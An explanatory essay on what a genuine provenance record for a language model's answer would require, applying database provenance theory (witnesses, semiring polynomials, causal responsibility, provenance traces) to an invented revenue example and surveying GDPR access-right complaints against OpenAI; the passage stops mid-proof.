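# What a Genuine Provenance Record for a Language Model Answer Would Require

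## What an answer is made from, and what a provenance record is

Provenance means origin and history. In the art world it is the record of who has owned a painting, and since the late 1990s database researchers have used the word for records of where a piece of data came from. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) defines it as a record of how a set of transformations produced one data item from others. Each transformation may be a database query, an update or a whole program. A language model's answer is also a data item, so its provenance record would be a document that sets out what the answer came from and the steps that produced it.

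Language models do not supply such a record by themselves. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 publications on the subject, describes current models as unable to trace their output back to the original data. The reasons lie in how a model produces an answer.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that developers set by training. They run the model over a large collection of text, called a corpus, and gradually adjust the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. They then train the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers to turn it into an assistant.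 According to Hohensinner and colleagues, the FineWeb corpus of filtered web pages contains up to 15 trillion tokens, and Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights.

When a user asks a question, the weights stay as they are. The model receives the context, which is all the text it is given for that one answer: the operator's instructions, the question, any retrieved documents and any tool results. From the context and the weights it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, and adds it to the text. Then the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. For a context x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

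P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

with every factor depending on the weights as well. Suppose the text so far ends in a euro sign, and the model gives "46" a probability of 0.95 and "50" a probability of 0.03. About three runs in a hundred will then continue with "50", from exactly the same context. (Operators can reduce this randomness, or tell the software always to take the most probable token.) A user sees one draw out of many possible ones. For provenance this matters a good deal, because a document can make an answer more or less likely without changing the particular answer that the user happened to get.

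The model only produces tokens, and other software handles the remaining steps. A search program may find documents that match the question and add passages from them to the context. If the operator has provided tools, such as a calculator or a currency converter, the context includes a description of them, and the model can produce a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. Some systems also rewrite the question before it reaches the model, or filter the answer afterwards. Hohensinner and colleagues count these steps as a grey zone between the inside and the outside of the system, since not every system has them. Users often see little of this process.

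An answer can therefore draw on the context, model memory, or both. Model memory is what the model can state from its trained weights without finding it in the context. Asked for the capital of Portugal with nothing else in the context, a model will answer "Lisbon" from memory. Asked for the notice period in a contract the user has pasted in, it needs the context. Even then, it needs its weights to process the contract's English. In that general sense every answer depends on the entire training corpus, so a useful record has to be narrower and show where the particular content of the answer came from.

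The context is much easier to record than model memory. It is a finite text, which the operator could store and number line by line. Training data shape the model's weights, but the weights contain no links back to the texts that shaped them, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, so a person who downloads every weight of an open model still has no list of its sources. The large developers also mostly keep their training corpora private for commercial reasons. If they published a corpus, outsiders could search it, but they would still have to work out which of its texts lay behind a given answer.

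### The revenue example

A small invented case makes the parts easier to keep in view. A user asks an assistant for the 2025 revenue, in euros, of a fictitious company called Northfield. The search program puts three documents into the context:

- d1, Northfield's annual report, which gives the revenue as $50 million
- d2, a press release that repeats the figure
- d3, an article with no bearing on the question

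The model requests an exchange rate, and the currency tool returns r = 0.92 euros to the dollar. The model answers "€46 million", which is 50 × 0.92.

Glavic separates data dependencies, the data items from which a result came, from transformation dependencies, the operations that produced it. In this example, the data are the dollar figure and the exchange rate, and the operations are a search, a tool call and a multiplication. Ordinary software carried out the search and the tool call and could log both. The tool returned only the rate, so the model did the multiplication, which that software could not log. If the euro figure was in the training corpus, the model could also have produced "€46 million" from memory, without multiplying or using the annual report in its context, and the user would have read the same words.

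The figure is duplicated in d1 and d2, so removing only one of them still leaves a copy. Glavic gives a similar database example, a query for the names of students and teachers who drink more than one cup of coffee a day. One student and one teacher who qualify are both called Peter, and the query returns the name once. The result "Peter" depends on both rows, but deleting only one of them leaves it in place. To predict the effect of a deletion, someone would need to know that either row is sufficient, as well as which rows are involved.

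### Support and influence

Whether a source supports an answer and whether it influenced the answer are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A source supports a claim if a reader could justify the claim from it, whether or not the model used it. A source influenced an answer if changing or removing it would have changed the answer or its probability. A careful reader can check support by comparing the source with the claim, but influence is a fact about one run of one model, so reading alone cannot establish it.

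Suppose Northfield also filed its accounts with a company register after the model's training ended, and the search program never fetched the filing. The filing supports the $50 million just as well as the annual report does, but it had no influence on the answer because it was in neither the context nor the corpus. Now suppose the user had added to the question, "I think it was around €60 million." If that remark makes "€46 million" less likely and "€60 million" more likely, it has influenced the answer, even though it cannot justify a revenue figure.

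In the example as it stands, d1 by itself supports only the dollar figure, and a reader also needs the exchange rate to justify "€46 million". The press release d2 also supports the dollar figure, but whether it influenced the answer depends in part on which change one tries. Removing d2 would probably leave the answer the same, since d1 remains, though the answer's probability might shift somewhat. Changing the figure in d2 to $60 million could have a larger effect, because the context would then contain two conflicting figures. Document d3 supports nothing here, and one would expect it to have had no influence, but that is a guess about the model until someone tests it.

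### What people mistake for a provenance record

Even a fully accurate provenance record does not prove that the answer is correct. The figure "€46 million" could be wrong because Northfield's annual report contains a misprint, or because the tool returned today's exchange rate where an accountant would use the average for 2025. The record would still help find the mistake by narrowing down where to look. In Glavic's coffee example, a user who knows that one of the people in the result does not drink coffee has to check one row of the database instead of six.

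A persuasive explanation is not enough either. If the user asks how the assistant arrived at its figure, the model will readily produce a fluent paragraph about an annual report and an exchange rate. The software samples this second answer token by token, like the first, with the first now in the context. The model could produce the same paragraph after a run in which the figure came from model memory, so the explanation may be accurate, but its plausibility is not evidence either way.

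Marks that identify a text as AI-generated, such as watermarks and signed labels, don't show what the text drew on. A list of supporting sources is closer to a provenance record, but someone could compile it afterward by searching for documents that agree with the answer. For "€46 million", such a list might include the filing in the company register, which wasn't used, and omit the exchange rate needed to get a figure in euros. It would also omit the steps that produced the answer.

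### Who needs such records, and the right to know a source

Engineers need provenance to find faults, and auditors need it to learn what a system did with data. Glavic illustrates the second use with a bank's database administrator who adds $10,000 to each of two accounts of his own. He selects them by balance, state and age so that his identity number doesn't appear in the command. The bank's audit log contains the command but does not show whose accounts it changed. Provenance would link the command to those accounts.

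In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Norway over a ChatGPT output that falsely accused a user of murdering two of his children. The complaint is about accuracy and asks for deletion and correction, but anyone falsely accused in this way also has an obvious reason to ask where the statement came from.

Article 15(1)(g) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people ask any organisation that controls the processing of their personal data for "any available information as to their source", if the organisation did not collect the data from them. Article 14(2)(f) requires organisations to disclose the source even without a request, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These rights cover only the source of personal data, which is less than a provenance record for an answer.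 On its face, the word "available" also limits the Article 15 duty to information that the organisation has, so a developer that never recorded where its text came from will have little to disclose.

Several people have tried to use their right of access against OpenAI. The fullest account is the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handles many of these cases because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. In June 2023 a user asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training material and for the names of the third parties that had supplied data about them. The user was dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch authority that October, and the case moved to Ireland. A year later OpenAI sent a copy of the personal data it held and explained that it used publicly available information from the internet. When the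 user objected again, OpenAI wrote that its training data do not link information to particular identities and that it has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this user's, but it conceded that such a search would miss other mentions.

The user asked for the names of the sources but received only a category, the public internet. The Data Protection Commission invited the user to object once more, heard nothing and treated the complaint as resolved. Its record describes no inspection of the training data, so the technical explanation relies on OpenAI's own account, though that account fits what researchers report about how developers assemble corpora and train on them. A complete index of the training data by person would have helped this user considerably by showing which texts mention them, but it would not have shown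 which of those texts, if any, contributed to a particular answer.

Other complaints have moved slowly. The lawyer Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, set out the case of the privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik, who accused OpenAI of failing to respect the right of access, among other breaches. The Polish regulator opened an investigation that September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT's output contained inaccurate data and that the data behind it could not be accessed. OpenAI replied to the person concerned in June, incompletely in noyb's view. In September the Austrian authority found that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaints unit in Dublin, according to the log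 in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the case as pending in autumn 2026, two years and five months after filing.

Courts have not settled what the right requires of a chatbot provider. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for a range of GDPR violations, the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The law can be more effective when a company keeps its data in user accounts, which it can look up. In December 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court ordered Meta to give users specific information about all their data, including its source, in a case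 that noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* traces back to 2014. OpenAI says it has nothing comparable to an account lookup for a training corpus.

The right of access may become narrower. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests as unfounded or excessive. This position is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the institutions will negotiate after that.

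## How databases define where a result came from

A relational database stores data in tables, and a query is a short program that computes a new table from them. Queries follow the exact rules of a formal language, so database researchers have been able to define which stored rows a result row came from. They have several definitions because "came from" can mean that an input contributed to the result in some way, that it was enough to produce the result, or that it contains the value the query copied.

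The revenue example fits these definitions if we treat the assistant as a database query. Its inputs are the documents d1, d2 and d3 and the exchange rate r. It takes the dollar revenue from any document that states it, multiplies it by r and returns the product once, even if several documents state the same revenue. Such a program is monotone, which means that adding an input never removes a result. If another document gave the revenue as $60 million, the program would add a second answer, €55.2 million, and keep the first. A real assistant would probably choose one of the two, and only experiments can show how far language models depart from monotone behaviour. The simplification is still useful because it shows what a full account of an answer looks like when the program is known.

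### Lineage and witnesses

One of the first formal definitions was lineage, the set of all input rows that contributed to a result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains it with the example of a travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, another lists tours, and a query finds the agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours is in the result because of its row in the agency table (t1) and its two boat tours (t5 and t6), so its lineage is {t1, t5, t6}.

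For a single database operation, a lineage must meet three conditions. Running the operation on the lineage alone must give exactly the result in question. Each row in the lineage must still produce some output when it is the only row used from its table. The lineage must also be the largest set that meets the first two conditions, so that it omits no contributor. For a query made of several operations, one traces the result back through each operation in turn. The lineage of "€46 million" is {d1, d2, r}. Document d3 fails the second condition because d3 and an exchange rate produce no revenue figure.

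A reader who sees only {t1, t5, t6} cannot tell that BayTours would be in the result with just one of its boat tours. Similarly, {d1, d2, r} could describe an answer that needed both documents, for example if each gave the revenue for one half of the year.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) addressed this with why-provenance, which is based on witnesses. A witness is any set of inputs sufficient to produce the result. If Q is the query, D the full set of inputs and t the result, then a subset D′ of D is a witness when t is in Q(D′). The four inputs of the revenue example have 16 subsets, and the six that contain r and at least one of d1 and d2, with or without d3, are witnesses. Each irrelevant input doubles the number of witnesses, so with 20 irrelevant documents instead of one, there would be more than three million.

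Why-provenance keeps only a small selection, which it builds up by following the query's operations. Where either of two rows would do, it collects the witnesses of both. Where the query combines two rows, it merges each witness of one with each witness of the other. The dollar figure has the witnesses {d1} and {d2}, the rate has the witness {r}, and the why-provenance of "€46 million" is

{{d1, r}, {d2, r}}

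This short list represents all six witnesses. Cheney and colleagues proved that every witness contains a member of the why-provenance. If the query is monotone, any set of inputs that contains such a member is also a witness.

Why-provenance also shows how to remove a result, which is useful if the result is wrong or someone has a right to have it removed. Removing it means breaking every witness by deleting at least one of its members. For "€46 million", deleting r breaks both witnesses, and so does deleting d1 and d2 together. Finding the smallest such deletion is easy here, but Cheney and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard for many ordinary kinds of query, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

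### Provenance as a polynomial

Why-provenance doesn't record how the query combined its inputs. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) proposed recording this in a formula and called the result how-provenance. Each input row gets a variable. When a query combines two rows, it multiplies their formulas to show that the rows were used together. When two rows lead to the same result, it adds their formulas to show that either would be enough. The resulting formula is called a provenance polynomial.

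In one of their examples, a query returns two results with the same lineage, which consists of two rows, here called a and b. The polynomial of the first result is 2a² + ab, which means that two derivations use row a twice and one uses a and b once each. The polynomial of the second is 2b² + ab. If b is unreliable, the first result still has two derivations that don't use it, while the second has none, and lineage alone would not show this difference.

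The polynomial for "€46 million" is

(d1 + d2) · r

The multiplication sign in the polynomial means only that the answer needs both a document and a rate. It doesn't represent the calculation 50 × 0.92, so the polynomial would be the same if the assistant had divided the revenue by a rate instead.

Provenance polynomials obey the laws of a commutative semiring. This is a set with an addition and a multiplication, a 0 and a 1, in which the following hold for all a, b and c:

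- a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) and a + 0 = a
- a · b = b · a, (a · b) · c = a · (b · c), a · 1 = a and a · 0 = 0
- a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c

Most of these laws are familiar from school arithmetic, but a semiring doesn't need subtraction or division. The choice of laws follows from how databases rearrange queries to save time. For example, a database may combine one table with two others separately and merge the results, instead of merging the two tables first. Green and colleagues proved that a standard set of such rearrangements remains valid for tables with annotated rows exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. The distributive law turns (d1 + d2) · r into d1 · r + d2 · r, whose two terms are the two witnesses in the why-provenance.

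The older definitions can be derived from the polynomial by discarding information. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) starts from the polynomial 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz, which represents nine derivations. Ignoring how often each derivation occurs and how often it uses a row leaves xy + y + xz, or the witnesses {x, y}, {y} and {x, z}. The first is superfluous because y is enough on its own, so the minimal witnesses are {y} and {x, z}. Putting all the rows into one set gives the lineage, {x, y, z}. None of these steps can be reversed, so someone who has stored only a list of sources can't later recover which of them would have been enough.

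### Evaluating the polynomial

Users can answer different questions with the same polynomial by assigning different values to its variables and choosing suitable meanings for addition and multiplication.

To find out whether the answer survives the deletion of d1, set d1 to 0 and the other inputs to 1, and read addition as "or" and multiplication as "and":

(0 or 1) and 1 = 1

The answer survives. Setting r to 0 instead gives 0, so the answer would disappear without the rate.

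To count the derivations, set every input to 1 and use ordinary arithmetic:

(1 + 1) × 1 = 2

To work out how far to trust the answer, give each input a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a user gives the annual report 0.9, the press release 0.6 and the currency tool 0.8. If several sources would do, the user can rely on the best of them, so addition becomes the maximum. If the answer needs several inputs at once, it is only as good as the weakest, so multiplication becomes the minimum:

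min(max(0.9, 0.6), 0.8) = 0.8

The currency tool's score limits the result. The press release has no effect on it, and a third document confirming the revenue would not change it either, because this calculation gives no credit for agreement between sources. Users who think doubts accumulate can keep the maximum but multiply the scores, as Tannen does in one example, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both versions satisfy the semiring laws. The appropriate choice depends on what the scores mean, and users cannot determine it from the provenance.

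Tannen treats access control in the same way. Each input carries a label such as "public" or "confidential". A result that needs several inputs takes the strictest of their labels, and if there is more than one way to derive it, the least strict derivation sets the label. If the copy of the annual report in the context were a confidential draft, while the press release and the exchange rate were public, the answer would count as public, because d2 and r are enough to derive it.

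These evaluations rest on a theorem by Green and colleagues. For a broad class of queries, substituting values from any commutative semiring into the polynomial gives the same result as rerunning the query on inputs that carry those values. A correct polynomial for an assistant's answer would be useful because it could replace reruns of a large model, which cost money and, with sampling, may turn out differently by chance. A database's polynomial follows from the text of the query, but nobody has a comparable text for a language model, so (d1 + d2) · r is a hypothesis about the assistant that someone would have to test.

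### Where a value was copied from

Buneman and colleagues distinguished why-provenance from where-provenance, which is the places in the source data from which a query took a value. Where-provenance applies to single cells of a table, whereas the definitions above apply to whole rows. In the travel portal, the where-provenance of the name "HarborCruz" in the result is the name cell in HarborCruz's row of the agency table. The tour that put HarborCruz in the result is part of the why-provenance, even if the query copied nothing from it.

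A value that a query computes has no where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a query for average boat-tour prices by destination, limited to averages above $250. It returns only $300, the average price of two Monterey tours that cost $400 and $200. The number 300 appears nowhere in the tables, although it has a lineage of two rows.

The 46 in "€46 million" has no where-provenance, because no document contains it. If the assistant had written "$50 million, or about €46 million", the 50 would have where-provenance in d1, d2 or both, depending on how the program read them, but the 46 would still have none. A link from the 46 to a page of the annual report can therefore be correct as why-provenance even though the number does not appear on that page.

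The polynomial cannot supply where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues show this with a table whose only row has a 1 in each of two columns. A query that swaps the columns returns the same row with the same polynomial as a query that leaves them in place, but each 1 comes from the other column. The same thing could happen with a document. Suppose Northfield's annual report gives revenue of $50 million and also mentions 50 branches. A program that took its 50 from the number of branches would return the correct revenue by accident, and a record that listed only documents would not show the error.

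Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. Two equivalent queries always return the same result, but one may copy a name from the agency table and the other from the tour table. Researchers have tried to remove this dependence by pooling the where-provenance of all equivalent queries. According to Glavic, the pooled version in effect contains every input cell that holds the same value as the output, whether or not the original query copied from it. Searching an assistant's sources for the words of its answer has a similar weakness, because it finds every place the words could have come from.

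Databases also differ in when they record provenance. The query behind the $300 average returns the price without the destination, so the figure alone doesn't show which tours to look at. To trace it, a database needs the intermediate row that pairs Monterey with $300, which it must either have stored or compute again. Cheney and colleagues distinguish eager systems, which carry provenance along while the query runs, from lazy ones, which work it out when someone asks. Eager systems need extra running time and storage. Lazy systems avoid most of that overhead but stop working if the source data are no longer available. In the revenue example, the currency tool will return a different rate next month, so nobody will be able to retrace how 50 became 46 unless the operator has stored the 0.92 rate.

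### Sufficient, necessary and minimal sources

With so many definitions available, one needs a way to judge them. Glavic sets out a series of requirements, which build on each other.

Sufficiency requires that the inputs named in the record produce the result by themselves, that is, form a witness. This rules out missing sources but not superfluous ones, so an operator could satisfy it by attaching the entire context, including d3, to every answer.

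Recording only necessary inputs, those that belong to every sufficient set, works when each fact has a single source but fails when sources duplicate each other. The sets {d1, r} and {d2, r} are each sufficient, so neither document is necessary, and r is the only necessary input. The record would therefore name the exchange rate as the sole source of Northfield's revenue, although the €46 million figure cannot be derived from the rate alone. If the press release, d2, were removed from the context, d1 would become necessary even though d1 itself had not changed. Duplication is common in the material that assistants search, since news sites and company pages often repeat the same figures.

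Requiring a sufficient set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is also sufficient, avoids the problem. The minimal sets here are {d1, r} and {d2, r}, and neither contains d3. Minimality gives no reason to prefer one set to the other, so a record has to list both or choose one arbitrarily.

### Causes and responsibility

Another approach is to intervene by removing an input and checking what happens to the result. An input x is a counterfactual cause of a result t if removing x alone makes t disappear, so that t is not in Q(D − {x}). The rate r is a counterfactual cause, but d1 and d2 are not.

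For monotone queries, this is equivalent to necessity. If the result disappears without x, no smaller set that lacks x can produce it either. Removing one input at a time therefore has the same limitation. Deleting either d1 or d3 alone leaves the answer in place, although d1 contains the revenue and d3 is irrelevant to the question.

Glavic describes a remedy that database researchers adapted from a theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An input x is an actual cause of t if there is some set Γ of other inputs, called a contingency, that meets two conditions:

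- t is in Q(D − Γ), so the result survives the removal of Γ
- t is not in Q(D − Γ − {x}), so it disappears if x goes as well

The contingency for d1 is {d2}, because the annual report becomes decisive once the press release is removed. The contingency for d2 is {d1}, and for r it is the empty set. No contingency makes d3 decisive, so this definition distinguishes d3 from d1, which removing one item at a time could not do.

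The size of the contingency also gives a measure of how much depends on an input. Its responsibility is

1 / (1 + size of its smallest contingency)

The rate has a responsibility of 1, and the two documents have 1/2 each. Glavic gives an example with the same structure, in which a customer's two orders of lettuce put him on a list of people who bought something cheap. The row with the price of lettuce has a responsibility of 1, and each order has 1/2.

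In the revenue example the scores add up to 2, so the annual report's score of 1/2 does not mean that half the answer came from it. If ten documents stated the revenue, each would score 1/10, and the rate would still score 1. A source can therefore score low because many others state the same fact, even if it is the most authoritative of them.

Responsibility in this form assumes that removing inputs makes a result disappear, but some results only change. A query that adds up all the prices in Glavic's grocery table returns $13.45, or $12.46 without the lettuce. He suggests measuring each input's relative contribution instead, which is about 7% for the lettuce at $0.99 and about 30% for the apples at $3.99. Assistants behave more like this query, since they usually still give some answer when an input is removed. Anyone who applies these definitions to assistants must first decide whether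 answers such as "roughly €46 million" and "€46.0 million" count as the same result.

The definitions also become harder to apply when a query is not monotone. For example, if a query returns every row of table R that is not in table S, each row is in the result partly because it is absent from S. An assistant's answers would depend on absences in the same way if it took corrections into account. If the context had included a notice withdrawing the $50 million figure, the assistant should not have answered "€46 million", so that answer depends on the absence of such a notice. A record cannot list everything that was absent, since even a table with five columns of 64-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible rows, nearly all of which are missing from any real table.

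The problem is worse when one exception cancels another. Glavic gives the query R − (S − T), in which a row of T cancels a row of S that would otherwise have removed a row of R from the result. The row of T clearly affects the result, but lineage leaves it out, and so does a later model of Glavic's own. The equivalent for Northfield would be a second notice declaring the first one mistaken. There would be no answer without the second notice, even though nobody would quote it as a source for the revenue.

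### Equivalent programs with different provenance

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result for every possible database. Several of the definitions can give equivalent queries different provenance, which violates the requirement Glavic calls syntax independence.

Cheney and colleagues use a table with three rows, t = (1, 2), t′ = (1, 3) and t″ = (4, 2). One query returns every row. Another returns each row that has the same first number as some row in the table. Every row matches itself, so the two queries always return the same rows. But the why-provenance of the result (1, 2) is {{t}} for the first query and {{t}, {t, t′}} for the second, because the second can match t with itself or with t′. The polynomials are t and t² + t · t′, respectively.

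The revenue example has a counterpart. Suppose a cautious programmer makes the assistant check the revenue against a document before converting it, but forgets to require that this be a different document. The check never fails, so the answers stay the same, and the polynomial becomes

(d1 + d2) · (d1 + d2) · r = d1² · r + 2 · d1 · d2 · r + d2² · r

There are now four derivations instead of two. The trust score is still 0.8 with maximum and minimum, but with multiplication it falls from 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, so a check that achieves nothing makes the answer look less reliable.

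The minimal witnesses are {d1, r} and {d2, r} in both versions. Minimal witnesses, causes and responsibility are syntax independent because they depend only on which inputs lead to which results. Cheney and colleagues class polynomials as dependent on how the query is written, but Glavic replies that this is true only if the database merges identical results. If it keeps duplicates, equivalent queries have the same polynomials. The two versions of the assistant are not equivalent in that setting, because one returns "€46 million" twice and the other four times.

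Syntax independence is not always an advantage. Glavic points out that someone looking for a mistake in a query needs provenance that reflects the query as written. Likewise, someone looking for a mistake in an assistant needs provenance that reflects how it computed the answer. Definitions that treat the program as a black box suit an outsider who can rerun a model with altered inputs but can't look inside it. However, they cannot distinguish two models that give the same answer to every input, even if one multiplies by the exchange rate and the other looks up the product in a memorised table.

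The last requirement, computability, is stricter than sufficiency. A reader must be able to reconstruct the result from its provenance alone, so the provenance has to include how the inputs fit together. The set {d1, d2, r} fails this test because it doesn't show whether the answer needs one document or two. The polynomial passes for the queries that Green and colleagues consider, which select, combine and merge rows, but it doesn't contain the arithmetic. To reconstruct "€46 million", a reader also needs the values 50 and 0.92 and the instruction to multiply them. Provenance traces, which are step-by-step records of a program's run, are meant to hold this kind of detail.

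### Adding model memory

None of these works deals with language models that can state facts from their training, so the calculation below is an extension of the database definitions and not a published result. Suppose Northfield's dollar revenue is also in model memory. Call this piece of memory w and treat it as one more input. It is a third source for the revenue figure, and the polynomial becomes

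(d1 + d2 + w) · r

If w can be removed, the annual report becomes decisive only once both d2 and w are removed. Its smallest contingency then has two members, so its responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The press release and w also have a responsibility of 1/3, and the rate's responsibility stays at 1.

In practice, an operator can easily remove a document from the context but has no comparable way to remove one fact from the weights. Glavic mentions that in the database version of the theory, users can declare that some inputs are not candidates for being causes. If w is one of these and always stays in place, its value is fixed at 1. With addition read as "or", d1 + d2 + 1 equals 1 whatever the documents contain, so the whole polynomial reduces to r. No contingency can then make either document decisive, so neither is a cause.

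The converted figure, m, might also be in the model's memory. Because m is enough by itself to produce the answer, the polynomial becomes (d1 + d2 + w) · r + m. If everything can be removed, r and m score 1/2 each, because each becomes decisive once the other is gone. The documents and w drop to 1/4. If m is fixed and cannot be removed, nothing in the context, including the exchange rate, is a cause of the answer.

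| Input | No memory | w removable | w fixed | w and m removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, annual report | 1/2 | 1/3 | not a cause | 1/4 |
| d2, press release | 1/2 | 1/3 | not a cause | 1/4 |
| r, exchange rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w, remembered dollar figure | – | 1/3 | fixed | 1/4 |
| m, remembered euro figure | – | – | – | 1/2 |

The documents are the same in every column, so a user who reads them would find equal support for the answer each time. But their responsibility for the answer depends on what the model has memorized, which the user cannot see. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking about facts the model cannot have learned, such as figures published after its training. Then w and m are 0, as in the first column, but only for those questions.

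The definitions describe what the inputs would have been enough to produce, so the third column doesn't show that the model ignored the annual report. The model may well have taken the figure from d1 in this run and never needed w as a backup. This distinction makes little difference for a database query, because the polynomial follows from the query and covers every derivation that the query allows. But one run of a language model may have followed just one of the derivations in the polynomial. The trust score has the same limitation, since 0.8 belongs to the derivation through the annual report. If the model took its figure from the press release, the derivation it used scores only 0.6.

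## Records that are true to the run, and the seven conditions

To find out which derivation a run followed, someone has to record the run. Programming-language researchers have worked out the conditions such a record must meet to count as an explanation of the result.

### Provenance traces

Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008), in *Provenance Traces*, define a trace as a step-by-step record of how a database query computed its result. Every part of every value gets a label, down to single fields and intermediate numbers, so each step can refer to the exact values it used. Their first example is a one-line program:

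if x = 5 then y + 42 else x

With x = 5 and y = 5, it returns 47. (The paper prints y = 42, which would give 84.) The trace has two steps:

- Test whether x equals 5. The outcome is "true".
- Because the outcome is "true", compute y + 42 and store it as the result.

The second step also contains the text of both branches, "y + 42" and "x", even though the run used only the first.

The older kinds of provenance can be derived from a trace. For example, following the copying steps back from a result gives its where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues prove that the provenance polynomial can also be derived from their traces. A trace also includes the arithmetic, which the polynomial leaves out. For "€46 million", the trace would contain a step that multiplies the 50 from a particular document by the 0.92 from the currency tool.

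### Consistency and fidelity

A trace is consistent if it describes what actually happened. It is inconsistent if, for example, it records an addition whose stored result is not the sum of the two numbers, a test as false when it came out true, or a loop over rows that were not in the table. The method in *Provenance Traces* provably produces only consistent traces.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement. The paper shows this by comparing three records of a single run, and the same comparison works for the program above. All three records in the table are true of the run with x = 5 and y = 5, but they lead to different predictions when an input changes.

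| Record of the run | Prediction if y were 10 | Prediction if x were 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is 47 | 47 | 47 |
| The result is y + 42 | 52 | 47 |
| x equals 5, so the result is y + 42; otherwise it would be x | 52 | 6 |
| What the program really returns | 52 | 6 |

Only the third record has fidelity, meaning it contains enough information to work out the result for other inputs. This is done by going through the trace again with the new values. The recorded steps still apply wherever a test comes out as before. If a test comes out differently, the other branch has to be run, so the trace must include that branch's text. Cheney and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives the same result as rerunning the program on the new inputs, provided they have the same type as the old ones.

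An assistant's explanation of its own answer usually resembles the second record. "The annual report gives $50 million, and I multiplied it by 0.92" may be true of the run, and it lets a reader correctly predict the answer for a different exchange rate. But it doesn't show what the assistant would have done if the press release had contradicted the annual report. Any rule the model has for such conflicts had no visible effect on this run, so a description of the visible steps omits it.

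### The replay record

A language model is a program too, so an operator could record a run with both guarantees without writing down a single step. It would be enough to store four things:

- the weights, with the software that runs them
- the full context
- the sampling seed, which is the number from which the software generates its random draws
- the arithmetic settings, such as the number format and the order of additions

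The arithmetic settings matter because computers round their results. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and such differences can shift a model's probabilities slightly.

Anyone with this replay record can run the model again, get "€46 million" and inspect every intermediate number, so the record is consistent. They can also change the figure in d1 to $60 million and see what the model outputs, so the record has fidelity, but only for changes to the context. If the user had asked about 2024 instead, the search program would have fetched other documents. To predict that answer, the operator would also need the search program and its index as they were that day.

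A reader would learn almost nothing from the replay record. A model that uses 100 billion weights for every token performs at least 100 billion multiplications per token, and none of them is labeled with a term such as "exchange rate". At one multiplication per second, a reader would need more than 3,000 years to read through those for a single token. The reader could learn something by changing inputs and rerunning the model, but would then be doing the investigation that a provenance record is supposed to spare them.

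Cheney and colleagues expected this difficulty. They compare traces to machine code and present them as the most detailed provenance one could imagine recording, a baseline for measuring what shorter records lose. Consistency and fidelity are standards of accuracy, so a record can meet both without being readable.

### Listing what the answer depends on

A shorter record would list only the inputs on which the result depends. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, count a part of the output as dependent on a part of the input if changing that input may change that output. In their example, a query computes the average molecular weight of the proteins in each chemical reaction. One protein's weight is listed as −700, which makes one of the averages negative, an impossible result. The dependency record for this average contains the weights that went into it and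 the identifiers that match proteins to reactions, since a different identifier could bring another protein into the average. It omits the proteins' names, so someone looking for the error can ignore them.

Each part of the input gets its own colour, and each part of the output carries the colours of the input parts it depends on. The record is dependency-correct if, for every colour c, any two inputs that differ only in the part coloured c give outputs that differ, in content or colours, only in parts that carry c.

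In the one-line program, the result 47 depends on both x and y. If x is 6, the result depends only on x, because changing y alone cannot affect it.

This definition handles duplicates, unlike the method of removing one input at a time. Suppose a record of "€46 million" listed neither d1 nor d2. If the record were correct, deleting the figure from d1 would leave both the answer and its list of colours unchanged. Since d2 would still be unlisted, deleting its figure too would also change nothing. But then no document would contain the revenue, so (leaving model memory aside) the answer would have to change. A correct record must therefore include at least one of the two documents.

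A record that lists every input is always correct, but Cheney and colleagues point out that it gives no information about the program. The fewer inputs a correct record lists, the more a reader learns from it. Unfortunately, finding the smallest correct record is undecidable, which means that no procedure can do it for every query. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any two queries that read the same input x. Build a new query that returns "true" if the two give the same result on x, or if an extra input y is true.
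2. The new query returns "true" whenever y is true. It therefore returns "true" for all inputs only if the two original queries agree on every x.
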